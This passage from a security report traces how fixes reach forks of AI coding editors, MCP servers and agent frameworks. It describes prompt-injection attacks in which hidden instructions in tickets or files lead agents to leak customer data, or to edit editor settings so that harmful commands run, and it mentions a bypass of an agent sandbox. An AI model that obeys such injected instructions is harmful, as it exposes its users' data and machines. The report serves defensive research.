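The study's data are also too old to cover most agent tools. The commit history dates from May 2024 and the OSV records from November 2024, the month Anthropic published MCP. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and nearly all MCP servers came later. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on newer data, although many agent tools are on GitHub and the method would work for them.

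### Slow fixes in well-funded forks

Lack of money doesn't fully explain slow fixes. Yi, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *BlockScope*, examined 16 blockchain projects that had copied code from Bitcoin or Ethereum, including Dogecoin, which had a market value of more than $40 billion at the time. They took 38 security fixes from Bitcoin and Ethereum and searched each fork for code that resembled the unfixed version. They found 110 flaws in 13 forks, 101 with their search tool and nine by hand.

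Dogecoin still had 16 of the 32 Bitcoin flaws in the study. Ethereum's forks did much better, with six flaws remaining and 19 fixed across all of them, though the study covered only six Ethereum fixes.

A fork can also pick up new flaws after it separates. Of the 110 flaws, 41 were in the code when the fork began. Another 25 came later, when developers copied newer Bitcoin or Ethereum code that contained a flaw and then missed the fix. The remaining 44 came from combinations of several changes. A fork that copies new features from the original but misses later fixes can therefore be worse off than if it had copied nothing.

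Fork developers had fixed 138 other flaws before the study. Four of the six Bitcoin forks with enough data released fewer than a fifth of their fixes within 200 days, and most of Dash's fixes took more than 800 days. Ethereum's forks released about half of their fixes within 100 days. These figures cover only flaws that fork developers eventually fixed.

Yi and colleagues reported all 110 flaws to the developers. By July 2022 the developers had fixed 30, accepted another 10, acknowledged 34 without promising a fix, and rejected four. They had not answered the other 32 reports. Eleven of those had gone to DigiByte, even though it was the only Bitcoin fork that had kept up with Bitcoin's own releases in adopting fixes.

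Developers responded best to flaws with a CVE number. Dogecoin's team quickly released a new version after fixing two such flaws but kept others that had no number on a to-do list. Only four of the 32 Bitcoin fixes had a CVE number. OpenClaw's derivatives would face the same problem, since most of OpenClaw's early advisories had no number either.

Bitcoin's developers discussed one of the CVE flaws, CVE-2021-3401, in a public proposal in August 2019, 18 months before its disclosure. Fork maintainers who followed Bitcoin's proposed changes could have fixed the flaw before attackers could read an advisory.

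### Cursor, Windsurf and the browser inside them

Cursor and Windsurf are code editors with a built-in AI agent. Both are based on VS Code, Microsoft's open-source editor, but the companies keep their source code private, so outsiders can't trace fixes into them through public history. They can still check which components the finished programs contain.

One of those components is Chromium, the open-source browser engine behind Google Chrome. VS Code gets it from Electron, a kit for building desktop programs. A fix that Google makes in Chromium normally passes through Electron and then VS Code before it reaches Cursor or Windsurf.

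In 2025 OX Security, which sells software security tools, found that both editors used VS Code 1.99.3 when version 1.103.2 was out. Their copies of Chromium were six major releases behind, while Microsoft kept the copy in VS Code up to date. The old Chromium version had at least 80 publicly known flaws, including four in CISA's KEV catalogue. OX concluded that the two companies could not update Chromium because they had fallen behind on VS Code.

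By October the count had risen to 94, according to OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten*. All 94 flaws had become public since the last engine update on 21 March. OX tested one of them, CVE-2025-7656, which crashed the latest versions of both editors but had no effect on an up-to-date VS Code. This is good evidence that the fix had not reached the editors, but weaker evidence of harm, because OX demonstrated only a crash. OX argues that the same flaw could let an attacker run code, but it had also acknowledged that a browser flaw may not apply to a desktop program. Nobody has checked how many of the other 93 apply to the editors.

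OX wrote to both companies on 12 October. Windsurf did not reply, and Cursor answered that it considered "self-DOS", meaning a user crashing their own program, out of scope. Cursor's security team replied more fully to a complaint on the company's forum, *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*. The team agreed that the editor had inherited known flaws and said it expected to ship fixes by the end of October. It also said that a realistic attack would require the user to follow a link and approve an action, and that it was considering faster updates while "preserving stability and compatibility". One customer wrote that their company had banned Cursor because of the first response.

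Both editors seem to have caught up, at least partly. A forum user later found Chromium 138 in Cursor, which is new enough to include the fix for the flaw OX tested, though exactly when Cursor updated is uncertain. KomodoSec (2025), a security consultancy, wrote on 30 October that the release notes for Cursor 2.0, published the day before, mentioned no new browser engine. It also wrote that Windsurf's October notes listed a newer one, so Windsurf had apparently updated without ever answering OX.

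Fixes to add-ons can also reach forks late. Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in VS Code's Python extension in November 2024, but Kilo Code's *Security Blindspots in Closed Source Forks* (2025) reports that Cursor users were still on an older, vulnerable version in May 2025. Kilo Code, which makes a competing coding assistant, blames closed source for the delay. Private code does make it harder for outsiders to notice a missing fix or contribute one, but many forks in the Software Heritage study also missed fixes, and every fork in that study was public. The larger problem in both cases is that someone has to merge the fixes, which gets harder as the fork adds its own features.

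Known flaws can also pass between companies when one acquires another's code. Google's Antigravity editor, released in late 2025, uses Windsurf code that Google licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes how a researcher found that Antigravity still had flaws they had reported to Windsurf in May 2025, including one that allowed remote command execution through prompt injection. The researcher could not tell whether Google knew about the reports when it released the editor. A company that licenses code could learn of such reports by asking the seller for a list of those still open.

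### A flaw that only the forks had

VS Code recommends extensions, so someone who opens a file for a cloud service, for example, may see a suggestion to install that service's extension. Microsoft doesn't allow other companies' editors to use its extension marketplace, so Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity use Open VSX, a registry run by the nonprofit Eclipse Foundation. But they had kept Microsoft's list of recommendations, and some of the recommended extensions did not exist on Open VSX. Anyone could have registered those names and uploaded harmful code, which the editors would have recommended to users.

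In *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, the security company Koi reports that it registered six of the names itself and uploaded placeholders that did nothing. More than 1,000 developers installed them, although the descriptions said they were placeholders.

Koi reported the problem to Cursor, Google and Windsurf on 23 and 24 November 2025. Cursor fixed it by 1 December. Google closed the report twice without fixing anything, then accepted it on 26 November after Koi explained the risk again. It removed 13 recommendations a month later. Koi pointed out that some were still there, and Google marked the problem as fixed on 1 January 2026. Windsurf never responded. The Hacker News (2026) also listed Trae, another editor based on VS Code, as affected.

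The list was correct for VS Code, so Microsoft had nothing to fix. Each fork's developers had to notice that the file they inherited no longer matched their product. The shared registry helped more than the shared code did, because the Eclipse Foundation checked the remaining names on the editors' lists and removed unofficial contributors. This also protected Windsurf's users without Windsurf having to act.

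In mid-2026 Pluto Security found that a related problem remained when people imported their VS Code extensions into these editors. The editors downloaded extensions with the same names from Open VSX instead of copying the files, and somebody else might have registered those names there. Cursor and Windsurf did this without a warning. Kiro, another VS Code fork, asked users whether they trusted the publisher, but showed the familiar name instead of the account that had uploaded the file.

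Pluto found 150 popular extension names that unrelated accounts had taken in this way. None of the copies contained harmful code yet, but imported extensions update themselves by default, so their owners could have added some later. Open VSX removed all 150. Pluto also told the editors' makers, who had not replied when it published. Its findings suggest that removing the bad recommendations had fixed only one of the problems caused by moving to a different registry.

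### The SQLite server that nobody upstream would fix

Anthropic's example MCP server for the SQLite database inserted outside text directly into database commands, so an attacker could change what a command did. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a customer support system in which an attacker could hide instructions in a support ticket. An agent that later read the ticket might follow them and email out customer data. The usual fix, known for decades, is to pass outside text to the database separately from the command.

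Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025, 13 days after Anthropic had archived the server. Anthropic replied that the code was out of scope because it was an archived demonstration, and planned no fix. The code had always come with a notice that it was an example and not for production use.

The number of vulnerable copies of the SQLite server in use is unknown. Trend Micro writes that people had forked the server more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, and concludes that the flaw exists in thousands of agents, many of them probably in live use. The fork count can't support that conclusion because it covers the whole repository, which also held Anthropic's Postgres, Slack and GitHub servers, among others. It includes people who forked the repository to work on another server or correct a typo, and it misses anyone who copied the SQLite code without using GitHub's fork button.

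With no upstream fix, each fork needed a developer who had heard about the flaw and was willing to repair it. At least one was repaired. In *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a post on Cursor's forum, the maintainer of a derivative says it no longer has the flaw, describes tests added to confirm this, and mentions that the original's flaw had been "reported in the news". Press coverage served the purpose that an alert would serve for a package, but few flaws in example code get that much coverage.

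A finder could also send a fix straight to the forks, as Datadog's engineer did with the Postgres server. The SQLite flaw was simple enough to fix this way, but the finder would first have to decide which of thousands of forks were worth fixing. The filters in the Software Heritage study would help, because they reduced 1.7 million forks to 86, few enough to check by hand.

### Republished servers

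Some copies reach users as ordinary packages under a different publisher's name. On 23 March 2026 the maintainer of AiDex, an MCP server that indexes code, published *Systematic MCP Server Forking as a Supply-Chain Attack Vector*. According to the advisory, an organisation called iflow-mcp had forked hundreds of MCP servers and republished them on npm, PyPI (the Python package registry) and its own marketplace without telling their authors. Most open-source licences allow this.

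The maintainer had not confirmed any change to the code beyond repackaging, although the advisory's title suggests an attack. The concern is that iflow-mcp could change the code at any time, and that users who recognised a server's name would assume the original author had approved the copy. The advisory does not list the "hundreds" of copied servers.

Even a non-malicious copy makes fixes harder to deliver. iflow-mcp republished AiDex 1.9.0 as @iflow-mcp/cscsoftware-aidex-mcp, so an advisory for aidex-mcp would not match it. Users of the copy would have to wait for iflow-mcp to adopt a fix and release its own update. Nobody has measured how often iflow-mcp does this.

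Other copies were hostile. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes attackers who made lookalike MCP servers and malicious forks to steal passwords and data. Researchers watched the campaign for four months. Users of Anthropic's archived servers who look for a maintained fork, as Datadog suggested for Postgres, have to judge the new publisher as well as the code, because a hostile fork can look just like a helpful one.

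npm offers one partial remedy, which the AiDex advisory recommends. Developers can publish a package with a verifiable link to the source code it came from. Users can then tell an official release from a copy, though only if they or their software check the link.

### Families of forked agents

Roo Code began as a fork of Cline, a coding agent that works inside VS Code, and Kilo Code began as a fork of Roo Code. A flaw in Cline's early code could therefore exist in all three. A fix made in Cline might reach Kilo Code only after Roo Code adopts it, unless Kilo Code's developers take it directly from Cline. No published study seems to have traced a security fix through these projects, so it is unclear whether fixes usually arrive within days, within months or not at all.

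Most of the evidence for such a study should exist, since all three projects have published their source code. A researcher could take each security fix in Cline and look for the same change in the other two, as Lefeuvre and colleagues did with copied fixes. Comparing advisories alone would be misleading. If Cline had an advisory for a flaw and Roo Code did not, Roo Code's developers might have fixed the flaw without announcing it, removed the affected feature long before, or missed it.

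Only one case of a fix moving between forked agents is clearly documented. Qwen Code quickly merged Google's fix for the login-address flaw in Gemini CLI. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because security companies were publicising the flaw and the Chinese technology company Alibaba backs Qwen Code, so other Gemini CLI fixes may not have moved as fast.

OpenClaw, with its more than 600 advisories, has the most fixes to pass on. At least five Chinese companies sell or host products based on it:

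| Product | Company | Relation to OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | Desktop edition that installs with one click |
| QClaw | Tencent | Assistant that people control through the messaging app WeChat |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Hosted service, which can also connect to a user's own copy of OpenClaw |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Cloud version with ready-made tools |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Cloud version for businesses |

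These arrangements probably affect who has to install a fix. The company can do it for customers of a hosted product, while users of a desktop edition have to install a new release. With KimiClaw, the company can update the hosted version, but people who connect their own copy of OpenClaw may have to update it themselves. In each case, a user who reads an OpenClaw advisory needs to know which version of OpenClaw the product contains.

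In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and all five products with 205 simulated attacks and found substantial weaknesses in all six. They measured how often attacks worked, which depends on the language model as well as the surrounding software, so the results can't show whether a product had OpenClaw's latest fixes.

The tests suggest that a derivative can have problems of its own. With both running on Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread from one machine to others succeeded 66.67% of the time with KimiClaw and 8.33% with OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the software, including KimiClaw's more permissive handling of tools. The percentages match 8 and 1 successes in 12 attempts, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the difference is large. If the cause is in what Moonshot AI added, no OpenClaw update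 would remove it.

### Copies without a history

Tracing commits doesn't work for code that developers pasted in without its history. The main way to find these copies is to search for similar code.

Yi and colleagues' results show how much small edits matter to such a search. They compared their tool with ReDeBug, an older one that looks for exact matches between lines:

| How the fork's code differed from the original | Flaws | Found by BlockScope | Found by ReDeBug |
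|---|---|---|---|
| Only in spacing, layout or comments | 49 | 49 | 42 |
| Different names or values | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Lines added, removed or changed | 56 | 48 | 15 |

More than half of the flaws were in code that somebody had changed since copying it, and the older tool missed most of those. BlockScope uses the code around a fix to find the right place in the other project, then measures how similar the two passages are. It still needs similar text, so it can't recognise a function that does the same job in different code. It also raised nine false alarms, seven of them in forks that had never taken the faulty change from Bitcoin.

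Coding agents are a newer source of copied code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests whether agents repeat a project's existing security flaws in the new code they write. The researchers gave agents identical tasks and varied only whether the existing code was safe or flawed. In 96 tasks, the agents built the server side of an application next to other existing applications. In 20 more pairs of tasks, they filled in a missing part of a real C or C++ project with similar code elsewhere in it.

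Agents reproduced the existing flaws in both settings. The wording of the instructions could make this more or less common but did not prevent it. The resulting code is hard to trace by either method because the agent puts it in a new commit and may adapt it to its task.

This makes it riskier to fix one copy of a flaw and leave the others, since an agent may imitate any copy that remains. It also weakens the argument that example code is harmless once its maker has archived it, at least where developers have kept that code in projects that agents now extend. When the researchers asked the agents to review or explain what they had written, the agents often recognised the flaw and traced it to the existing code. Developers could ask for such a review before accepting a change, though the experiments do not show how many flaws this would catch in everyday use.

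## The same flaw in separately written tools

Separately written tools can have the same flaw because their developers solve the same problem in the same obvious way. Any program that trains language models, for example, has to load model files, and any assistant that uses a local MCP server has to start it.

LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two programs for adapting language models to new data, both let users choose which model files to load through a web page. Neither checked the files for safety before loading them, so a malicious file could run code on the machine. LLaMA-Factory's flaw became public as CVE-2025-53002, but its fix could not help ms-swift, whose developers had built the feature differently. LLaMA-Factory passes the file's location directly to its loading code, while ms-swift starts a separate program to load the file. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen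 and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scanner that follows direct calls between functions can fail to trace the connection at that step.

### Patterns in 251 public flaws

Dong and colleagues, who work at the University of Hong Kong, the technology company Tencent and Southeast University, published their study in May 2026. They collected 688 GitHub repositories of software for building and running AI systems. Agent frameworks were the largest group, with 373. The researchers also gathered 251 flaws that had become public since January 2024, and for 232 of them public sources explained what triggers the flaw. The strongest patterns each appeared in four to seven projects:

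| Pattern | Flaws | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that use up a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Missing or faulty access checks | 13 | 4 |
| Fetching any web address that a stranger supplies | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe loading of model files | 9 | 5 |

These patterns cover 49 flaws, about a fifth of the 232. The flaws in loading model files probably have a lot in common, but "access checks" is such a broad category that its 13 flaws may not. All 251 flaws came from just 18 projects, so the table describes software that people had already searched.

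The collection includes 124 projects started in 2023, 262 in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026. In February 2026, just after OpenClaw became famous, developers started 53 agent frameworks. Dong and colleagues judged that 36 resembled OpenClaw, nine resembled it partly and eight did not. The 73 projects of all kinds started that month had 72 different owners.

The 36 projects that resemble OpenClaw don't necessarily share its flaws. Some may contain copied code, while others may only have a similar design, and the count doesn't separate the two. Either way, any project that decides which commands to approve by analysing their text could repeat OpenClaw's mistakes. Many of the 36 may also have nobody checking OpenClaw's advisories, since only six of them were among the 428 projects in the collection that were last active in March.

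### Searching from a known flaw

Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a system that starts from a public flaw and uses language models to look for variants in other projects. They tested it with eight known flaws and 20 target projects. It reported 31 candidates, and the researchers judged 24 of them correct. They also gave the task to Claude Code and to Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter a conventional scanner's warnings.

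| Tool | Candidates | Correct | Precision | Share of the 69 known variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 31 | 24 | 77% | 35% |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39% | 36% |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 38% | 14% |

The 69 variants are those that at least one of the three tools found, so the true shares are lower if all three missed some. InfraScope's advantage is that it raised fewer false alarms for maintainers to check, seven against Claude Code's 39, and processed about a seventh as much text.

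InfraScope missed 45 of the known variants, mostly because it stopped before opening the relevant files. The researchers limited it to three rounds of searching per project. When they allowed more rounds on GPT-SoVITS, the voice-generation program with the most misses, it reported the missing candidates after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. InfraScope ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, and a current model would probably find more.

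Twelve of the 24 correct findings, in ms-swift and two other projects, matched the LLaMA-Factory flaw. Another five matched a flaw in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, but all five were in other Nvidia projects. Those projects may share code or developers, so these five findings are weaker evidence that separate teams make the same mistake.

A known flaw can also help find others in the same project. Starting from an OpenClaw flaw that let commands bypass the approval list, InfraScope found another in the same part of the program and one in the code that checks who may give voice commands through Discord. It found a third, in the Android app, only after the researchers corrected its map of the project. Across both tests, it found more than 20 new flaws. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVE numbers.

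Several of the false alarms involved programs that run code on purpose, such as a notebook that executes whatever its authorised user types. InfraScope could show that the code ran, but it could not always determine whether the person supplying it was supposed to be able to run it. The makers of MCP and a security company publicly disagreed over the same question.

### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

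An assistant can connect to a remote MCP server over the network or start a local one. To start a local server, it reads a command from its settings and passes that command to the MCP library, which runs it and exchanges text with the new program. This is a "stdio" connection in the MCP standard, named after the standard input and output channels that programs use. The library runs any command it receives, even one that doesn't start an MCP server.

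OX Security argued in April 2026 that this is a design flaw. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers began with GPT Researcher, a program that writes research reports and lets users add their own MCP servers. They found that a user could run any command on the machine hosting the program. They first suspected LangChain's MCP add-on, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's library. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls the behaviour an architectural decision that developers inherit in every supported language. OX sent more than 30 reports to makers of affected products and ran commands on six companies' live services to demonstrate the problem.

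OX's largest numbers are a poor measure of how many people were at risk. It counted more than 150 million downloads, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives 73 million for Anthropic's Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These add up to 152 million, but LiteLLM and FastMCP build on the library, so one installation can be counted more than once. Many of those programs also never let a stranger choose a command. OX estimates that there were up to 200,000 vulnerable instances and reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

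OX had contacted Anthropic on 7 January. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and said it was not a valid vulnerability, because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain also called it expected. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections and to make developers responsible for using them safely. The Model Context Protocol project's reasoning, given on its security page, is that a local server is a program the user has chosen to run, so a hostile one can already do whatever the user's own programs can, and the library does not try to contain it.

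Anthropic's answer works for a coding assistant on a laptop, where the owner of the machine approves the command. It doesn't work well for GPT Researcher, because a visitor can choose the command and someone else's machine runs it. The library behaves the same way in both cases and can't detect which one applies. Anthropic can fairly say that GPT Researcher's developers gave visitors that choice, but OX can also fairly object that nothing in the library warned the developers.

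OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists rejections from other companies, including Amazon, Nvidia and the makers of Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Some said their products exist to run code, some said the developers who use their library are responsible for its safety, and some said the commands run in isolation from other customers' data. OX accepts that isolation protects the data but notes that attackers could still use the machines to mine cryptocurrency or hide their own traffic.

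The same advisory lists five related flaws that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, in products including MCP Inspector, LibreChat and Cursor. That supports OX's view that the library makes this mistake easy, and suggests that attackers could have found the flaw on their own.

### Which products have a fix

OX's advisory covers more products than its original list of ten CVE numbers, and later records add some of the missing details. VPN Central's *Critical Flowise flaw enables command execution through MCP adapters* gives the corrected version of Flowise, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26015* (2026) gives that of DocsGPT, a tool for asking questions about documents. Chainlit, a kit for building chat applications, was not among OX's findings. Researchers at SPL Security reported its flaw, which HOL's *CVE-2026-45018* describes.

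| Product | Kind of fix | Version or date |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Limits which programs can start a server; only administrators can use the test functions | 1.83.6-nightly, then 1.83.7-stable, by April 2026 |
| Bisheng | Patched, according to OX; details not published | By April 2026 |
| DocsGPT | Patched | Official website by April 2026; version 0.16.0 for other users, recorded on 29 April |
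| Flowise | Patched | 3.1.0 |
| Chainlit | Patched | 2.12.0 |
| Upsonic | Warning before use, no change to what can run | 0.72.0 |
| Letta | Patched on its own website only | By the time of OX's advisory |
| LangBot | None available in June 2026 | Advisory dated 15 July 2026 |
| Langflow | None listed | Reported 11 January, acknowledged 18 March 2026 |
| Windsurf | None listed | Reported by April 2026 |
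| GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | None listed | Reported by April 2026 |

"None listed" means that OX's advisory names no fixed version, though some of these projects may have released a fix since. For LangBot, a platform for running chatbots, Intruder found no fixed version when it reviewed the flaw, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-54449* (2026) gives the later advisory date. OX's advisory now lists versions up to 4.10.0 as affected, so a newer one may be safe.

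Bisheng's entry relies on OX's report. In June, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026), a database record for Bisheng's CVE number, listed no product, version or severity score. OX's original table also gave Bisheng's number to Jaaz, an AI design tool, though the later advisory has the correct number for Jaaz. Someone who looked up either product by CVE number that month could easily have concluded that it had no known flaw.

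OX's advisory also seems to have the Flowise version range backwards, since it lists versions after 3.1.0 as affected. VPN Central, citing GitHub's advisory, reports that the flaw affects versions up to 3.0.13.

### Fixing the protocol or each product

In its technical account of the research, OX suggested two changes to Anthropic's libraries. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance, so that users only choose from a list. Or the libraries could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer turned on an option whose name marked it as unsafe.

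One change to the library could reach thousands of products. OX says it would protect all of them "instantly", but each product would first have to adopt the new library version. MCP also has official libraries in several languages, and the project's security page says maintainers who receive a report should check whether the others have the same problem and coordinate the fixes. That would be a big improvement on how the check against hostile websites spread, which reached the Ruby library eight months after the TypeScript one.

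A strict default would also break software that works safely today. Developers who start a server with a custom command would have to change their programs before upgrading the library, and some would turn on the unsafe option without thinking about it. But a reviewer or scanner could at least find that option in the code.

Flowise, Upsonic and Chainlit each had a list of permitted programs. Researchers got past all three lists because they controlled which programs could start but not everything those programs could be told to do. MCP servers usually start through general-purpose programs that can run almost any code. A list of complete commands would close this gap, but users could then add only the servers that the developer had anticipated.

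Products can check who is making a request, which the library can't. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) describe in *Security Update* how LiteLLM, the company they run, changed its product. Even before the fix, an attacker needed a valid key to reach the flaw. After the fix, only administrators can use the functions for testing a new server, and the product checks every command against a list of permitted programs. It repeats the check each time a server starts, so it also covers settings saved before the update. Some servers with older settings will stop working until an administrator changes the settings or adds their program to the list.

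Penligent, a security company, argues that the danger comes from letting untrusted people influence which programs are launched, not from launching programs in itself. This seems right, and it means that product makers have to do most of the work of preventing the flaw. But when so many separate teams misuse the same function, its maintainers can best make the mistake harder. Adding an option marked as unsafe would take them little work compared with the repairs it could prevent. Anthropic's updated policy does less because it helps only the developers who read it.

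### IDEsaster

In December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk published a set of flaws in AI code editors and coding assistants under the name IDEsaster. IDE stands for integrated development environment, a code editor with built-in tools. Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in about six months, and 24 of them had CVE numbers, according to The Hacker News (2025). They affected Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Cline and JetBrains' assistant Junie, among others. Marzouk reports that every AI editor tested was vulnerable to the same general kinds of attack.

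In these attacks, a prompt injection manipulates the model, the agent then takes an action that needs no approval, and that action sets off an ordinary feature of the editor. For example, many editors let a settings file name a helper program to run. This was fairly safe when only the programmer changed the settings, but an agent that can write to the same file can be tricked into naming a harmful program. Marzouk says that the makers ignore the underlying editor when they assess risks and "treat their features as inherently safe" because those features have existed for years.

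The vendors did not all treat these findings as flaws:

| Consequence | Products with a CVE number | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The editor sends private data to an outside server | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie | Copilot and Kiro: no CVE; Claude Code: security warning |
| A changed settings file makes the editor run a harmful program | Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed | Claude Code: security warning |
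| A changed workspace file, which groups project folders, has the same effect | Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code | None reported |

Users of Cursor and Roo Code had a CVE record for all three kinds of attack, and Copilot's users had one for two of the three. Users of Claude Code had to find a warning. These records don't show how well a vendor fixed a flaw, and a vendor may have acted on a flaw that has no CVE number.

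Shared code explains some of the pattern. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are forks of VS Code, and Copilot runs inside it. Resilient Cyber, which interviewed Marzouk, traces the flaws to the editor layer these tools share. Microsoft could have reduced the risk for several of them by changing VS Code, although the forks would still have had to merge the change. Zed and JetBrains have their own editors, so their flaws are better evidence that separate teams make the same mistake when they add an agent to an editor designed for people.

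### How a mitigation spreads as an idea

The developers of separate tools can still adopt the same protections. Four come up repeatedly in the responses to IDEsaster and the MCP dispute.

One defense is to ask the user before an agent changes a settings file. This would interrupt two of the three kinds of IDEsaster attack, which rely on the agent being allowed to write project files without asking. OX tested coding assistants for its April 2026 research and found that Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot all required at least one user action before their MCP settings could change. Windsurf did not, and it was the only one to receive a CVE number from that part of the research.

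OX's tests show what each product did in early 2026, but not when it started asking for approval or why, so they don't establish whether IDEsaster, published four months earlier, led to the near-agreement among these products. OX also found that users could approve a change without knowing what it contained. Penligent notes that MCP's official guidance recommends showing the exact command, explaining that it will run code on the user's machine, and asking for explicit approval.

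Another protection is to ignore a project's own settings until the user says that they trust the folder. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex CLI had a flaw, CVE-2025-61260, in which it read a list of MCP servers from the project folder and started them without asking, so anyone who could alter those files could choose the commands it ran. Asking for trust doesn't protect users who trust a malicious project. The Hacker News describes a flaw in Google's Antigravity that let such a project install a backdoor, which ran every time the editor started, even after the user had finished working in that folder.

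Developers can also run an agent's commands in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the internet. Marzouk recommends this to the makers of AI editors, and OX recommends it to anyone who runs MCP servers. Claude Code has had such a sandbox since 20 October 2025, about six weeks before the IDEsaster findings appeared. The dates don't establish who influenced whom, since Marzouk had been finding these flaws for months and could have reported some to Anthropic before the sandbox was released. Sandboxes also need security fixes of their own, as Guan showed by finding a way around Claude Code's.

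The remaining option is to put safer behaviour into the standard. The Model Context Protocol project has a security group whose work includes isolating local servers and maintaining good-practice guidance. Products can ignore most of the current advice on local servers, whereas a library's default applies to every new program that uses the library unless the developer changes it.

Lists of permitted programs have the clearest paper trail, because several projects describe theirs in release notes or documentation:

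| Project | When | What connects it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Flowise and Upsonic | Before OX's tests | No stated connection |
| LiteLLM | Version 1.83.6-nightly, by April 2026 | Credits OX with reporting the flaw |
| llmist, another toolkit for building agents | After LiteLLM's CVE | Cites LiteLLM's CVE |
| Chainlit | Before version 2.12.0, which corrected it | No stated connection |

Only llmist's documentation links its list to another project's flaw. LiteLLM added its list after Flowise and Upsonic added theirs, but that is no evidence that its developers copied them. Allowing only what is on a list is standard advice in computer security, so teams can adopt it independently, just as they introduce the same flaw independently. A link in the release notes, matching code or a developer's own account would be much better evidence of copying.

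Different teams can also make the same mistake in the protection itself. The lists in Flowise, Upsonic and Chainlit all had the same gap, although nothing suggests that the three shared code. llmist's *MCP Security* calls its own list "a necessary mitigation, not a sufficient one". It warns that a permitted program can still install a harmful package, and that the list does not isolate a running program. Developers who take the idea from llmist can read about these limits on the same page, while LiteLLM's post describes only what its list blocks.
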